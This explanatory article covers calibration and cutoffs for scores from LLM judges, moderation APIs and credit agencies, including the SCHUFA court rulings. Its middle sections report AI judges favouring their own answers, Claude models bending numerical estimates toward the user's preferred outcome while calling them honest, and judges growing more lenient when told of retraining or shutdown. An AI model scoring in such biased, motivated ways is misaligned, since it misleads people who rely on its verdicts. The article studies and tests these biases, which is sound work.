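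The number of errors among the labelled answers has to be low enough to rule out luck. If the judge made 2 errors in 100 accepted verdicts, its true error rate could plausibly be about 6%, so these verdicts wouldn't show with 95% confidence that the rate is below a 5% limit. With no errors, 59 accepted verdicts would be just enough to show this.

The researchers tested four small judges on factual questions from four collections. The average error rate stayed at or below the limit in every test. With a 20% limit, one judge ruled on 82% of answers in one collection with web searches, and 7% without them. With a 5% limit, no judge ruled on more than 21% of answers and many ruled on almost none, so people would have to judge the rest.

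The guarantee assumes that new answers come from the same population as the labelled ones. Strictly, it holds only for cutoffs fixed in advance, but the method searches many pairs of cutoffs for the one that accepts the most answers. Badshah and colleagues also report a more cautious version that accounts for this search. The method needs the judge's probabilities, which some suppliers don't provide. In the main tests, another language model decided which answers were right by comparing them with reference answers, so the error rates measure disagreement with that model rather than with people.

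An overall error limit, like accuracy, counts every error the same. If 90% of answers are good, a judge that passes everything meets a 10% limit. A team worried about passing bad answers should also limit the share of bad answers that pass. It should not report the pass rate among accepted verdicts as the rate for all answers, because the judge may abstain more often on bad answers than on good ones.

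Sending uncertain cases to another model may not improve accuracy much. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this with a decision model first and a fast, cheap language model as backup, accuracy never rose by more than 2.7 points over the best single judge. The backup tended to make the same mistakes as the decision model. Using the two together often reduced costs, though, because the decision models were much cheaper.

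### Moderation scores and silent updates

All these methods assume that the judge does not change after the team tests it. But many websites and app developers rely on moderation services whose suppliers can change the model while the customer's cutoff stays the same.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free service that scores text and images from 0 to 1 in categories such as harassment, self-harm and violence. It also returns a yes-or-no flag, but customers can apply their own cutoffs to the scores. OpenAI states in its documentation that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time".

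Suppose a website hides comments that score at least 0.8, and an update lowers all the scores without changing their order. If 1,000 comments a day used to reach 0.8 and only 400 still do, the site will show 600 comments a day that it would have hidden before. A ranking test wouldn't reveal the problem. The same problem arises when a new heart-risk equation replaces an old one and the cutoff stays the same.

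OpenAI has previously changed what its moderation scores are supposed to mean. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, summarises what appears to be older documentation, which warned customers not to interpret the scores as probabilities. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, which introduced the omni-moderation model in September 2024, describes the new scores as calibrated to the likelihood that content belongs in a category. A customer that kept a cutoff of 0.8 may therefore have applied a different standard after the change.

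OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* reports accuracy tests from the time of the model's release, so the tests don't cover later data or models. OpenAI's *Moderations* lists both "omni-moderation-latest" and a version of the model with the date in its name. A customer that requests the dated version can avoid an unannounced switch to a different model, as long as OpenAI leaves that version unchanged.

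Customers need to interpret the scores carefully even when the model hasn't been updated. OpenAI advises them to treat the scores as signals rather than automatic decisions to block content. A chatbot's refusal to help with something harmful can trigger a flag because the refusal mentions the harm. A score of 0 may also mean that the model didn't assess the category. If a customer submits an image without text, the model returns 0 for harassment and other categories that it can assess only in text.

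To detect an update, a customer can rescore a fixed set of labelled examples at regular intervals. The customer also needs to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice on 82 items and got the same verdict on only 71. They had requested most of their models by undated names, so they couldn't rule out an update as one reason for differences between runs eight days apart.

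A cutoff can stay safe when part of the system changes. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after about three months and found that fewer than half of the top results overlapped with the originals. With the old cutoffs, the error rate stayed within each limit, and the share of answers that the judge ruled on changed by no more than about six percentage points. They used the same judge, so this doesn't show that a cutoff would stay safe with a new judge model.

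The Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, will remain active until 31 December 2026, according to the *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it. Jigsaw also says it won't help customers move to a replacement. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure for research, including the evaluation of language models. After the closure, researchers who reported toxicity rates based on Perspective's scores won't be able to score new models the same way.

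A cutoff of 0.8 on Perspective won't necessarily select the same comments on another service. Customers can work out an equivalent cutoff by scoring the same comments on both services, but only until Perspective shuts down. With human labels for those comments, they could also check whether the old cutoff was right.

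## Scores that favour one decision

A supplier can sometimes steer its customers' decisions without reporting a wrong probability, because it can choose whichever accurate scores lead to the decision it prefers. A company that sells fraud checks, for example, might earn more when its customers flag more payments. A calibration test can't detect this choice, because it only checks whether the scores match outcomes.

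### The prosecutor's score

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Three in ten defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, but the judge knows the method and the prosecutor must report the results truthfully.

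The prosecutor's report works like a risk score. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a thorough investigation would reveal which ones. The prosecutor instead designs an investigation that gives a score of 0.5 to all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and a score of 0 to the other 40. Half of the people who score 0.5 are guilty and nobody who scores 0 is, so the score is perfectly calibrated.

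| Score | Convicted | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0.21 |
| The prosecutor's score | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 1 for the guilty, 0 for the innocent | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prosecutor's score doubles convictions from 30 to 60. The judge makes 30 errors, as many as by acquitting everyone. Since a cutoff of 0.5 means that both kinds of error are equally bad, the judge is no better off, and all the benefit of the investigation goes to the prosecutor.

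The expected calibration error is zero, and so is the judge's regret, because no other way of using these scores would do better. The Brier score, a proper scoring rule, reflects the lost information, since it is 0.15 for these scores and 0 for the fully informative score. But the judge needs that comparison to detect the loss, because an honest forecaster would also get 0.15 if nobody could tell which of the 60 were guilty.

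Calibration limits this kind of steering. If a decider with cutoff *t* acts on a group because of its calibrated scores, at least a fraction *t* of that group must be positive. The group can't contain more positives than there are in total, so if the overall positive rate is π, the group can make up at most π/*t* of all cases. For the prosecutor, that limit is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. With a positive rate of 15% and a cutoff of 0.1, the limit is above 100%, so a supplier could get the decider to act on everyone by giving every case a score of 0.15.

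The supplier has to know the cutoff to do this well. If the judge's cutoff were 0.6, the prosecutor's score would lead to no convictions. If it were 0.4, the judge would still convict 60 people but would be better off than without the score. A supplier with many customers may therefore find it hard to steer them all, and a decider can protect itself by keeping its cutoff private.

### Withheld features

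A supplier can also make a score less informative by leaving out inputs. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that a lender could discriminate while using calibrated scores, by basing them on applicants' neighbourhoods and ignoring their incomes and credit histories. If people from a minority group mostly live in neighbourhoods with more defaults, many of them who would have repaid will be unable to borrow.

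Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose default risk is above 10%. Northside and Southside each have 1,000 applicants, and every applicant has a risk of either 4% or 24%, depending on income. Northside has 900 applicants at 4% and 100 at 24%, for an average of 6%. Southside has 600 at 4% and 400 at 24%, for an average of 12%.

With scores based only on neighbourhood, the lender approves everyone in Northside and nobody in Southside. It makes 1,000 loans, of which 60 default. If the scores used income, it would make 1,500 loans, all to people with a 4% risk of default, and 60 would still default. Leaving out income therefore means 500 fewer loans without reducing the number of defaults.

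Suppose half the applicants are Black and half are white, with 80% of the Black applicants living in Southside and 80% of the white applicants in Northside. Suppose also that within each neighbourhood the two groups have the same mix of risks. The neighbourhood score is then calibrated for both groups, but the lender refuses 80% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants. With the income-based score, it would refuse 34% and 16%.

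A lender that did this deliberately would lose money, but an outside supplier might not. A supplier that had no income data could produce the same scores, and a calibration test can't distinguish the two cases. A lender with its own income records could at least discover that something was missing, because income would predict default among applicants with the same score.

### What decision calibration protects

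*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a supplier could use past data to learn the score that best serves its own purposes. The score must have *decision calibration*, which means that for every decider and every action, the average score equals the average outcome among the cases where that decider takes that action. A decider with one cutoff needs only two checks, one for the cases it acts on and one for the rest.

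Requiring scores to match outcomes on average across the cases that get the same decision is weaker than requiring full calibration. Suppose ten defendants score 0.6 and eight of them are guilty, while another ten score 0.8 and six are guilty. Both scores are wrong, but their average is 0.7 and 14 of the 20 are guilty, so the errors cancel. A judge with a cutoff of 0.5 should convict both groups anyway.

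Decision calibration guarantees that a decider who acts as if the scores were correct has no *swap regret*, meaning it couldn't do better by consistently replacing one action with another, such as acquitting whenever the score is high enough to convict. If each requirement holds only to within ε, the decider could gain at most 2*Lm*ε from such replacements, where *m* is the number of actions and *L* limits how quickly its payoff changes with the outcome. With two actions, *L* equal to 1 and an error of 0.01, it could gain at most 0.04 per case.

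The prosecutor's score satisfies decision calibration perfectly. The judge does at least as well using the score as ignoring it, but calibration does not require the prosecutor to disclose the information left out. Tang and colleagues prove that every way of selectively revealing information to a decision-maker who knows the method corresponds to some perfectly calibrated score, and vice versa.

The algorithm finds a score that is nearly the best for the supplier within a chosen class. It repeatedly picks the model that most benefits the supplier, then raises the penalties for breaking the calibration requirements. The final score comes from a model drawn at random from those picked. With a single decider, the supplier does nearly as well as it could with the same class of models if it knew the exact distribution of cases.

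The results are mathematical, so they don't show how often suppliers behave this way. The supplier's aim may also be good. The paper's examples include a power company that forecasts strain on the grid to encourage customers to save energy.

Small errors can matter a lot near a cutoff. In another of the paper's examples, every case has a 50% chance of being positive and the decider's cutoff is 0.5. The supplier can choose the action for every case by scoring it slightly above or below 0.5. The decider loses nothing on average, because both actions are equally good for it, but the people scored may care very much which one it takes.

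*Persuasive Calibration* (2025) studies a similar problem using expected calibration error. If the trial judge tolerated a calibration error of 0.03, the prosecutor could add six more innocent people to the group that scores 0.5. Only 30 of those 66 people would be guilty, and the judge would reach 36 wrong verdicts, six more than by acquitting everyone.

### Judge models and their own answers

A judge model can favour some answers even if nobody intended it to. Most of the research is on *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. Self-preference is hard to distinguish from good judgement, because a strong model's answers may actually be better.

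One approach is to compare how different judges rank the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. The effect ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Judges also ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did, but this figure includes the judges' own answers.

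Random error could explain some of the smaller effects. The other judges put Qwen's answers near the bottom, so a Qwen judge that ranked partly at random would tend to move them up. But Claude Opus 5's answers were usually near the top, so random error would have moved them down, and Opus ranked them 0.97 positions higher than the other judges did. Physicians hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which judges were right.

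A model that favours its own answers when ranking doesn't necessarily favour them when scoring. Compared with the other judges, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale, perhaps because it grades strictly in general. A team that keeps the top-ranked answer would therefore favour Terra's answers by using it as the judge, while a team with a fixed score cutoff might reject more of them.

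Tasks with checkable answers give firmer evidence of error. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 judges decide whether answers met requirements that software could verify, such as passing a code test. For requirements that an answer had failed, they compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own answers and those of unrelated models. On coding tasks, eight of the 12 judges wrongly passed their own answers significantly more often. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models, although its errors were rare and its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. On instruction-following tasks, the difference was significant for only two judges.

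The same study found that self-preference could shift a model's score by up to 10 points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Some judges, including Llama 4 Maverick, scored their own answers more harshly. This part had no objective answer key, so the researchers used the majority vote of five models as the reference. A panel of judges from different families reduced self-preference on the instruction-following tasks but didn't remove it. Related models can favour one another too. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found signs of this in nine of 12 pairings among Qwen-based models.

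### A control that removes most of the effect

A judge might choose its own wrong answer simply because the question is too hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating four earlier studies' experiments with a control. Where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, they replaced it with another model's inferior answer and measured how often the judge chose that answer over the competitor's.

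On a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers about 65% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 42% of the time, so only the 23-point difference could be self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, this correction left 10.4% of the effect that the original method measured, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

The results for news summaries reversed. On one collection, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries 49% of the time but other models' inferior summaries about 67% of the time. Some self-preference remained elsewhere, especially among larger Qwen models. The tests used older models, and for subjective tasks other language models decided which answer was better.

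Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences, then scored selections from all ten models from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. After the researchers accounted for the selections' quality and each judge's strictness, the advantage was 0.18 points. It fell to almost zero when they dropped two judges that gave nearly every selection one of two scores. An analysis that kept all ten judges but let the effect vary between them also found no significant self-preference.

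Chae and colleagues then labelled each selection with a supposed source, which was not always the true one. Selections labelled "your own selection" scored about 4.9 on average, and those labelled "another language model" scored 4.5. All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label, while the true source made almost no difference.

In Ansari and colleagues' study, by contrast, naming the models reduced self-preference by about 0.09 positions. One possible reason is that a judge may not know which name is its own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favoured whichever identity the researchers gave them, even a false one, and that the preference disappeared when they queried the models through APIs.

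The results of other label experiments also conflict. *The Quiet Bundling* had Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, grade 25 pieces of Python code labelled with random authors, and found that neither meaningfully favoured its own company. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, telling that model or Claude Opus 4.6 that Claude had written a transcript changed the transcript's rating by less than 0.2 points out of 10. An older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed clearer favouritism.

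Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that Claude's coding agent gave higher scores to answers labelled as coming from Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o, though one model had written them all. Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Asking for fair ratings removed the bias from Claude's agent but not from Codex. A team therefore can't assume that a result for one judge will hold for another, or for the same judge on a different task.

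### Telling a model what will follow

Few published experiments involve telling a model what will happen if its number crosses a cutoff. The closest is another test by Betley and colleagues, who asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt said that the user and a friend would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a given cutoff, and to a bad cause otherwise. Another version swapped the causes. The cutoff was the model's own median estimate when the prompt didn't mention donations, so a model that ignored the donation would send the money to the good cause about half the time.

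Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates on the side of the cutoff that favoured the good cause about 90% of the time, compared with about 58% for GPT-5.6. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million spots, then revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million. This was below the cutoff of 40 million, so the money went to the good cause. Its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest.

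The models may have been trying to please the user, who had made clear which result would be good. In a version where the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would choose the charity, Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly. The bias is a problem for anyone relying on the number, whatever its cause. But a guess about giraffe spots is easier to shift than a grade based on a detailed rubric, so the effect on grading could be much smaller. The researchers also developed their tests mainly on Claude models, which makes the comparison between companies less reliable.

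In a more realistic test, models estimated the probability that the AI bubble would burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic than when the user named another company. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Some models treated the question as one about the named company's prospects, which could justify a different answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also favoured Anthropic in a question about progress towards general AI, where the company's name appeared only as a tag on a quoted post.

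Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested judge models directly. Three judges labelled 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe, first with a neutral prompt and then with a warning about the consequences. One warning said that low-scoring models would be retrained, another that they would be shut down, and a third that high-scoring models would be used by millions of people. In the largest drop the paper highlights, DeepSeek-R1 labelled 33.1% of subtly harmful answers unsafe with the neutral prompt and 23.3% when warned that high scores would lead to wider use. The researchers had expected that warning to make judges stricter.

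The overall effect is weaker than this suggests. The paper reports average falls of 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points across its two safety benchmarks, but its detailed results give an average of about 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, answer type and warning, the share labelled unsafe fell in 46, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. The experiment also had no control prompt in which the added sentence didn't mention consequences. All three warnings made the judges more lenient on average, as would happen if any mention of an important safety check had that effect on them.

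### Keeping the highest scorer

Selection can make a score less reliable even if the judge has no preference and never changes. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 questions and always answers the 500 easy ones well and the 500 hard ones badly. The judge's cutoff passes 80% of good answers and 5% of bad ones.

If the chatbot gives one answer to each question, 400 good answers and 25 bad ones pass, so 94% of the answers above the cutoff are good. The chatbot could instead generate several answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, which passes if any of them would. With ten bad answers, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

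| Answers generated per question | Good answers kept and passed | Bad answers kept and passed | Share of passing answers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 5 | 500 | 113 | 82% |
| 10 | 500 | 201 | 71% |
| 50 | 500 | 462 | 52% |

The chatbot now passes on all the easy questions, but almost all the hard ones also have a bad answer above the cutoff. Together these raise the pass rate from 43% to 96%, so the chatbot's improvement looks enormous. A team that measured the judge's reliability on single answers would expect 94% of the passing answers to be good.

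The calculation assumes that the judge's errors on different answers to the same question are independent. If the judge tends to spot the same mistake every time, fewer bad answers will get through. A score calibrated separately for easy and hard questions would avoid the problem, because every answer to a hard question would score zero.

Selecting the highest-scoring answer also favours answers that the judge overrates. If 2% of answers contain something that earns a top grade regardless of quality, such as a confident reference to a source that doesn't exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 answers will contain it. Mortgage lenders that submit the higher of two credit scores cause a milder form of the same problem. In each case, the user needs to measure calibration on what remains after selection. For the chatbot, that means labelling a sample of the answers it keeps.

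### Tests a decider can run

The simplest test for a judge model is to have it score the same answers under different stated consequences. The decider should reverse the consequences in half the runs, so that a high score is welcome in some and unwelcome in others. The decider should also test prompts with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, which Gupta and colleagues didn't do, and repeat the neutral prompt to see how much verdicts vary when the prompt stays the same. Suppose changing the consequence alters 40 of 400 verdicts, 30 towards a pass and 10 towards a fail. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Whatever the result, there is usually no reason to tell the judge the cutoff or what will follow from its score.

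Hiding the source is also easy and removes the effect of source labels that Chae and colleagues found, but it won't remove a preference for a familiar style or way of reasoning. To check for that preference, the decider can have people label some of the judge's own answers and some from unrelated models, then compare how often the judge wrongly passes each kind. Using answers of similar quality to the same questions provides the control that Roytburg and colleagues found important. If people can't label enough answers, the decider can look for where the judge's verdicts differ from those of judges from other model families, though these may share some of the same faults.

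The decider should also compare outcomes on either side of the cutoff. Suppose people label 140 answers that scored just above the cutoff and 140 just below it. If 80% of the lower group are good but only 65% of the higher group, the judge has probably given some weak answers scores high enough to pass. The decider can then check whether those answers come from a particular source. In lending, this test requires the lender to make some loans to people just below the cutoff.

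Comparing scores with outcomes won't show that a calibrated score like the prosecutor's favours one decision, because half the people who score 0.5 are guilty. An unusual cluster of scores at the cutoff is a better clue. In that example, 60 people score exactly 0.5 and nobody scores between 0 and 0.5. The decider should count everyone scored, not just those it accepted, because its own decisions can cause a jump at the cutoff, as lenders' behaviour did for US mortgages at a credit score of 620. If the decider changes its cutoff and tells the supplier, and the cluster moves to the new cutoff, the supplier is probably designing the score around it.

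The decider can also investigate a random sample of the cases in the cluster. A trial judge who did this would find that further evidence cleanly separated the guilty from the innocent. A lender could do the same by checking incomes among applicants with the same score. Such a difference proves that the score left out useful information, but the decider would still need to know what data the supplier had before concluding that the supplier left it out on purpose.

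## German credit scores before the European court

A lender that doubts a credit score can compare it with repayments or check applicants' incomes, but a refused borrower can't do either and usually doesn't know which facts lowered the score or where the lender set its cutoff. In December 2023 the European Union's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score can count as a decision in its own right, even when a bank chose the cutoff.

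### A refused loan and a trade secret

In July 2018 a German woman applied for a €5,000 loan from TeamBank's EasyCredit service. TeamBank asked Germany's largest credit agency, SCHUFA, for her score, which was 85.96%. If that was a calibrated probability of repayment, about one in seven borrowers with the same score would default. TeamBank called the score "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, according to the trade publication PPC Land, although SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment.

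She asked SCHUFA to give her the data behind the score and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but said that the individual factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She challenged the rejection before the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which referred the central question to the Court of Justice of the European Union as case C-634/21.

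### When a score is a decision

The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

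In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered three conditions. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but under its preamble a decision may include a "measure", and the court found this broad enough to cover calculating a credit score. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. Third, the decision must significantly affect the person. The court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

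The court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the borrower couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have decided nothing. She could ask the bank, but the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. To close this gap, the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

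SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court thought that only section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act could provide one. It doubted that the section did, because it regulated the use of scores but not their production. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

### A supplier that can't tell whether it has decided

Under this ruling, the same score can be a decision at one bank and not at another. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that a supplier must tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not yet know how its customers will use the score.

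Suppose three banks buy the same score. At each bank, 1,000 applicants score just below 90% and another 1,000 score just above it.

| Bank | Refused just below 90% | Refused just above 90% | How the bank decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 980 | 100 | Refuses almost everyone below 90% |
| B | 400 | 350 | Weighs the score with income and debts |
| C | 970 | 960 | Lends only to people with very high incomes |

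The score is decisive at Bank A and has little influence at Bank B. Bank C refuses almost all applicants who score just below 90%, but it also refuses almost all who score just above. The Wiesbaden court's finding about refusals therefore does not by itself show that a score was decisive. A court would also need to know what happened to similar applicants with higher scores.

The banks hold those records. SCHUFA records both credit enquiries and the contracts that follow, as Huertas explains in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, so it may be able to estimate the figures. But an enquiry without a contract could mean that the applicant turned down the bank's offer.

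A supplier can try to control by contract how customers use its score. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, report that credit agencies typically tell lenders not to decide on the score alone, and argue that the ruling therefore rests on a questionable premise. But such a clause, which Bank A might also have signed, shows only what lenders agreed to do.

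Verfassungsblog suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, whatever the buyer does with it. The agency would then know its duties in advance, but it would have to meet the conditions for automated decisions even if all its customers used the score as Bank B does.

### German courts disagree about proof

German courts have since disagreed about what a borrower must prove. The table is based on PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, which reviews the case law two years after the European ruling.

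| Court | Date | Evidence that the score was decisive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig Regional Court | 29 May 2024 | An abstract risk that it would be decisive was enough | Ban on automated scoring |
| Munich Higher Regional Court | 25 February 2025 | Required specific proof about the decision | Claim failed |
| Bamberg Regional Court | 26 March 2025 | Accepted letters from banks and the fact that businesses pay for the score | Ban on automated scoring of the claimant, and €1,000 |
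| Bayreuth Regional Court | 29 April 2025 | Presumed it was decisive unless SCHUFA proved otherwise | €3,000 for several violations |
| Nuremberg Higher Regional Court | 24 June 2025 | Required specific proof about the decision | Claim failed |

SCHUFA said it would appeal the three regional court judgments. The higher courts pointed out that the European court hadn't presumed that scores are generally decisive, and that German law requires lenders to consider other factors, such as income and assets.

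The second argument is weaker than it looks, because a bank can check every applicant's income and still refuse everyone who scores below its cutoff. The score then decides the outcome for applicants with enough income. Borrowers have brought these cases only against SCHUFA, so they have to prove how a bank made its decision when the bank isn't a party. But the Leipzig approach has the opposite fault, because it could make SCHUFA responsible for a decision at Bank B that SCHUFA's score hardly affected.

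The original case returned to Wiesbaden, where the court ruled on 19 November 2025. According to PPC Land, the court found that TeamBank relied on the score enough for Article 22 to apply, although TeamBank had argued that it was one factor among many. TeamBank requested the score for every application, and it had developed a special version of the scoring model for EasyCredit that drew on its own records of defaults.

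That special version was good statistical practice, since EasyCredit attracts riskier borrowers than ordinary bank loans do, and a score calibrated on other borrowers could understate the risk of EasyCredit's borrowers. But the court also treated the tailoring as evidence that the score carried substantial weight. A supplier that tailors a score to one customer's borrowers may therefore find it harder to argue that it merely provides information.

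### What the supplier has to explain

By then the Court of Justice had also clarified what a person can ask to know about an automated decision. Its February 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) concerned a phone company that had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

The court held that the company responsible for the automated decision must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complicated formula isn't enough. Showing how much different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

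The Wiesbaden court applied this ruling and found that SCHUFA's general description was insufficient. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA must say which kinds of data it used, why they help to predict repayment and whether the borrower's neighbourhood affected the score. It must also rank the factors by influence and explain how changes to them would alter the score. It doesn't have to disclose its formula or the groups it compared her with. The court ordered the Hesse commissioner to act but let the commissioner decide how, and it allowed an appeal.

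SCHUFA must also explain why 85.96% meant "significantly increased to high risk", although PPC Land attributes that description to TeamBank. SCHUFA can explain the score, but it can't fully explain the category, which depends on TeamBank's view of risk. If SCHUFA told the borrower that closing one account would have raised her score to 88%, only TeamBank could tell her whether that would have been enough.

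### The 12-criterion score

On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score based on 12 criteria instead of about 250. SCHUFA describes it as the world's first completely transparent credit score. It runs from 0 to 999, and each criterion earns a published number of points, so people can calculate their own total. For example, someone with no recorded payment problems gets 264 points for that criterion. Someone who has just settled an overdue debt gets 100, which rises to 152 after two years. If the debt is still unsettled, SCHUFA gives no score.

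The points make the calculation easier to follow, but a lender or borrower needs a separate table to convert them into odds. The old percentage looked like a probability of repayment. Huertas warns that the two scales aren't comparable, so 98.5% on the old one doesn't become 985 points on the new one.

The new score also replaces six versions for different industries, including banks, phone companies and online shops. Consumers and companies now see the same number, but it may mean a different risk at a bank than at a phone company, so each company still needs its own data to choose a cutoff. SCHUFA says tests by its customers confirmed the new score's predictive accuracy. Huertas advises lenders to check whether the score alone gives them enough information.

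By March 2026, about a quarter of the companies that had used the industry scores had switched, and the old scores will remain available until the end of 2028. SCHUFA expected 83% of people to stay in the same score class, 9% to move up and 8% to move down. SCHUFA has records on about 68 million people, so 8% would be more than 5 million. Most of those moving down would go from "excellent" to "good", which would matter only at companies that treat the two classes differently.

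*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), examines complaints that people made between March and May 2026. It reports that some people's ratings fell although their finances and payment habits hadn't changed, and that others lost points for moving home or switching provider. Some who asked SCHUFA for reasons got only general replies. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts objected to his score of 695. The federation selected striking cases and says they can't show how common these problems are.

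Those complaints don't prove that the score predicts badly, because someone can manage money sensibly and still belong to a group that defaults more often. But the case of the man with €300,000 does show the drawback of leaving savings out of a score, and a lender that checked them might decide differently. The federation also asks how people can find out whether their score will get them a loan or a phone contract. Publishing the points doesn't answer that, because each company chooses its own cutoff.

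### A new legal basis in section 37a

Germany has replaced section 31 of its Federal Data Protection Act with section 37a. The final text appeared on 18 May 2026 in the official law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), and took effect on 20 November 2026. Section 37a creates an exception to the ban in Article 22 for scores that predict a person's behaviour to inform a decision about a contract, or that predict a person's ability and willingness to pay. Unlike section 31, it covers producing a score as well as using one.

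Under the exception, a score may not use health data or other especially sensitive information, or a person's age, sex, name, address, social media data or bank transactions. The remaining data must be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method, and nobody may score a child. On request, the supplier must disclose the data and criteria it used, the weights of the most influential ones, how informative the score is, and who received it.

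The old section allowed scores to use addresses as long as they weren't the only data. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a committee report explaining the change, says that this did too little to prevent discrimination and was easy to circumvent. The new rule would prevent the kind of neighbourhood-based score that led to everyone in Southside being refused in the earlier example. It is less clear whether the rule also covers how long someone has lived at an address. A complaint to vzbv about a mistake in the recorded "age" of an address suggests that SCHUFA used this information in spring 2026. SCHUFA says that a person's own age isn't one of its criteria, according to the consumer finance publisher Biallo (2026).

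Excluding bank transactions protects privacy but may make scores less informative, because transactions can show whether someone has enough income to repay. Lenders can still check income separately. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) objected to a February draft's bans on address and account data, arguing that they endangered established fraud prevention methods. The committee later said that the section does not cover fraud checks such as comparing addresses in online shopping.

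The new section doesn't define when a score is decisive, although the credit agency CRIF (2024) had criticised an earlier draft for the same omission. Because the section is an exception to Article 22, it is unclear how far its conditions bind a supplier whose score isn't decisive. The Wiesbaden court had asked whether German law could impose extra conditions on such scores, but the European court didn't need to answer.

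The committee suggests that suppliers could use a Gini coefficient to explain how informative a score is. In credit scoring, this is usually twice the AUROC minus 1, so an AUROC of 0.78 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.56. Like the AUROC, it measures how well the whole model ranks people, not how well it is calibrated. The committee also recommends comparing the person's score with those of other parts of the population, but that doesn't test calibration either. The borrower would learn more from a table of default rates at each score.

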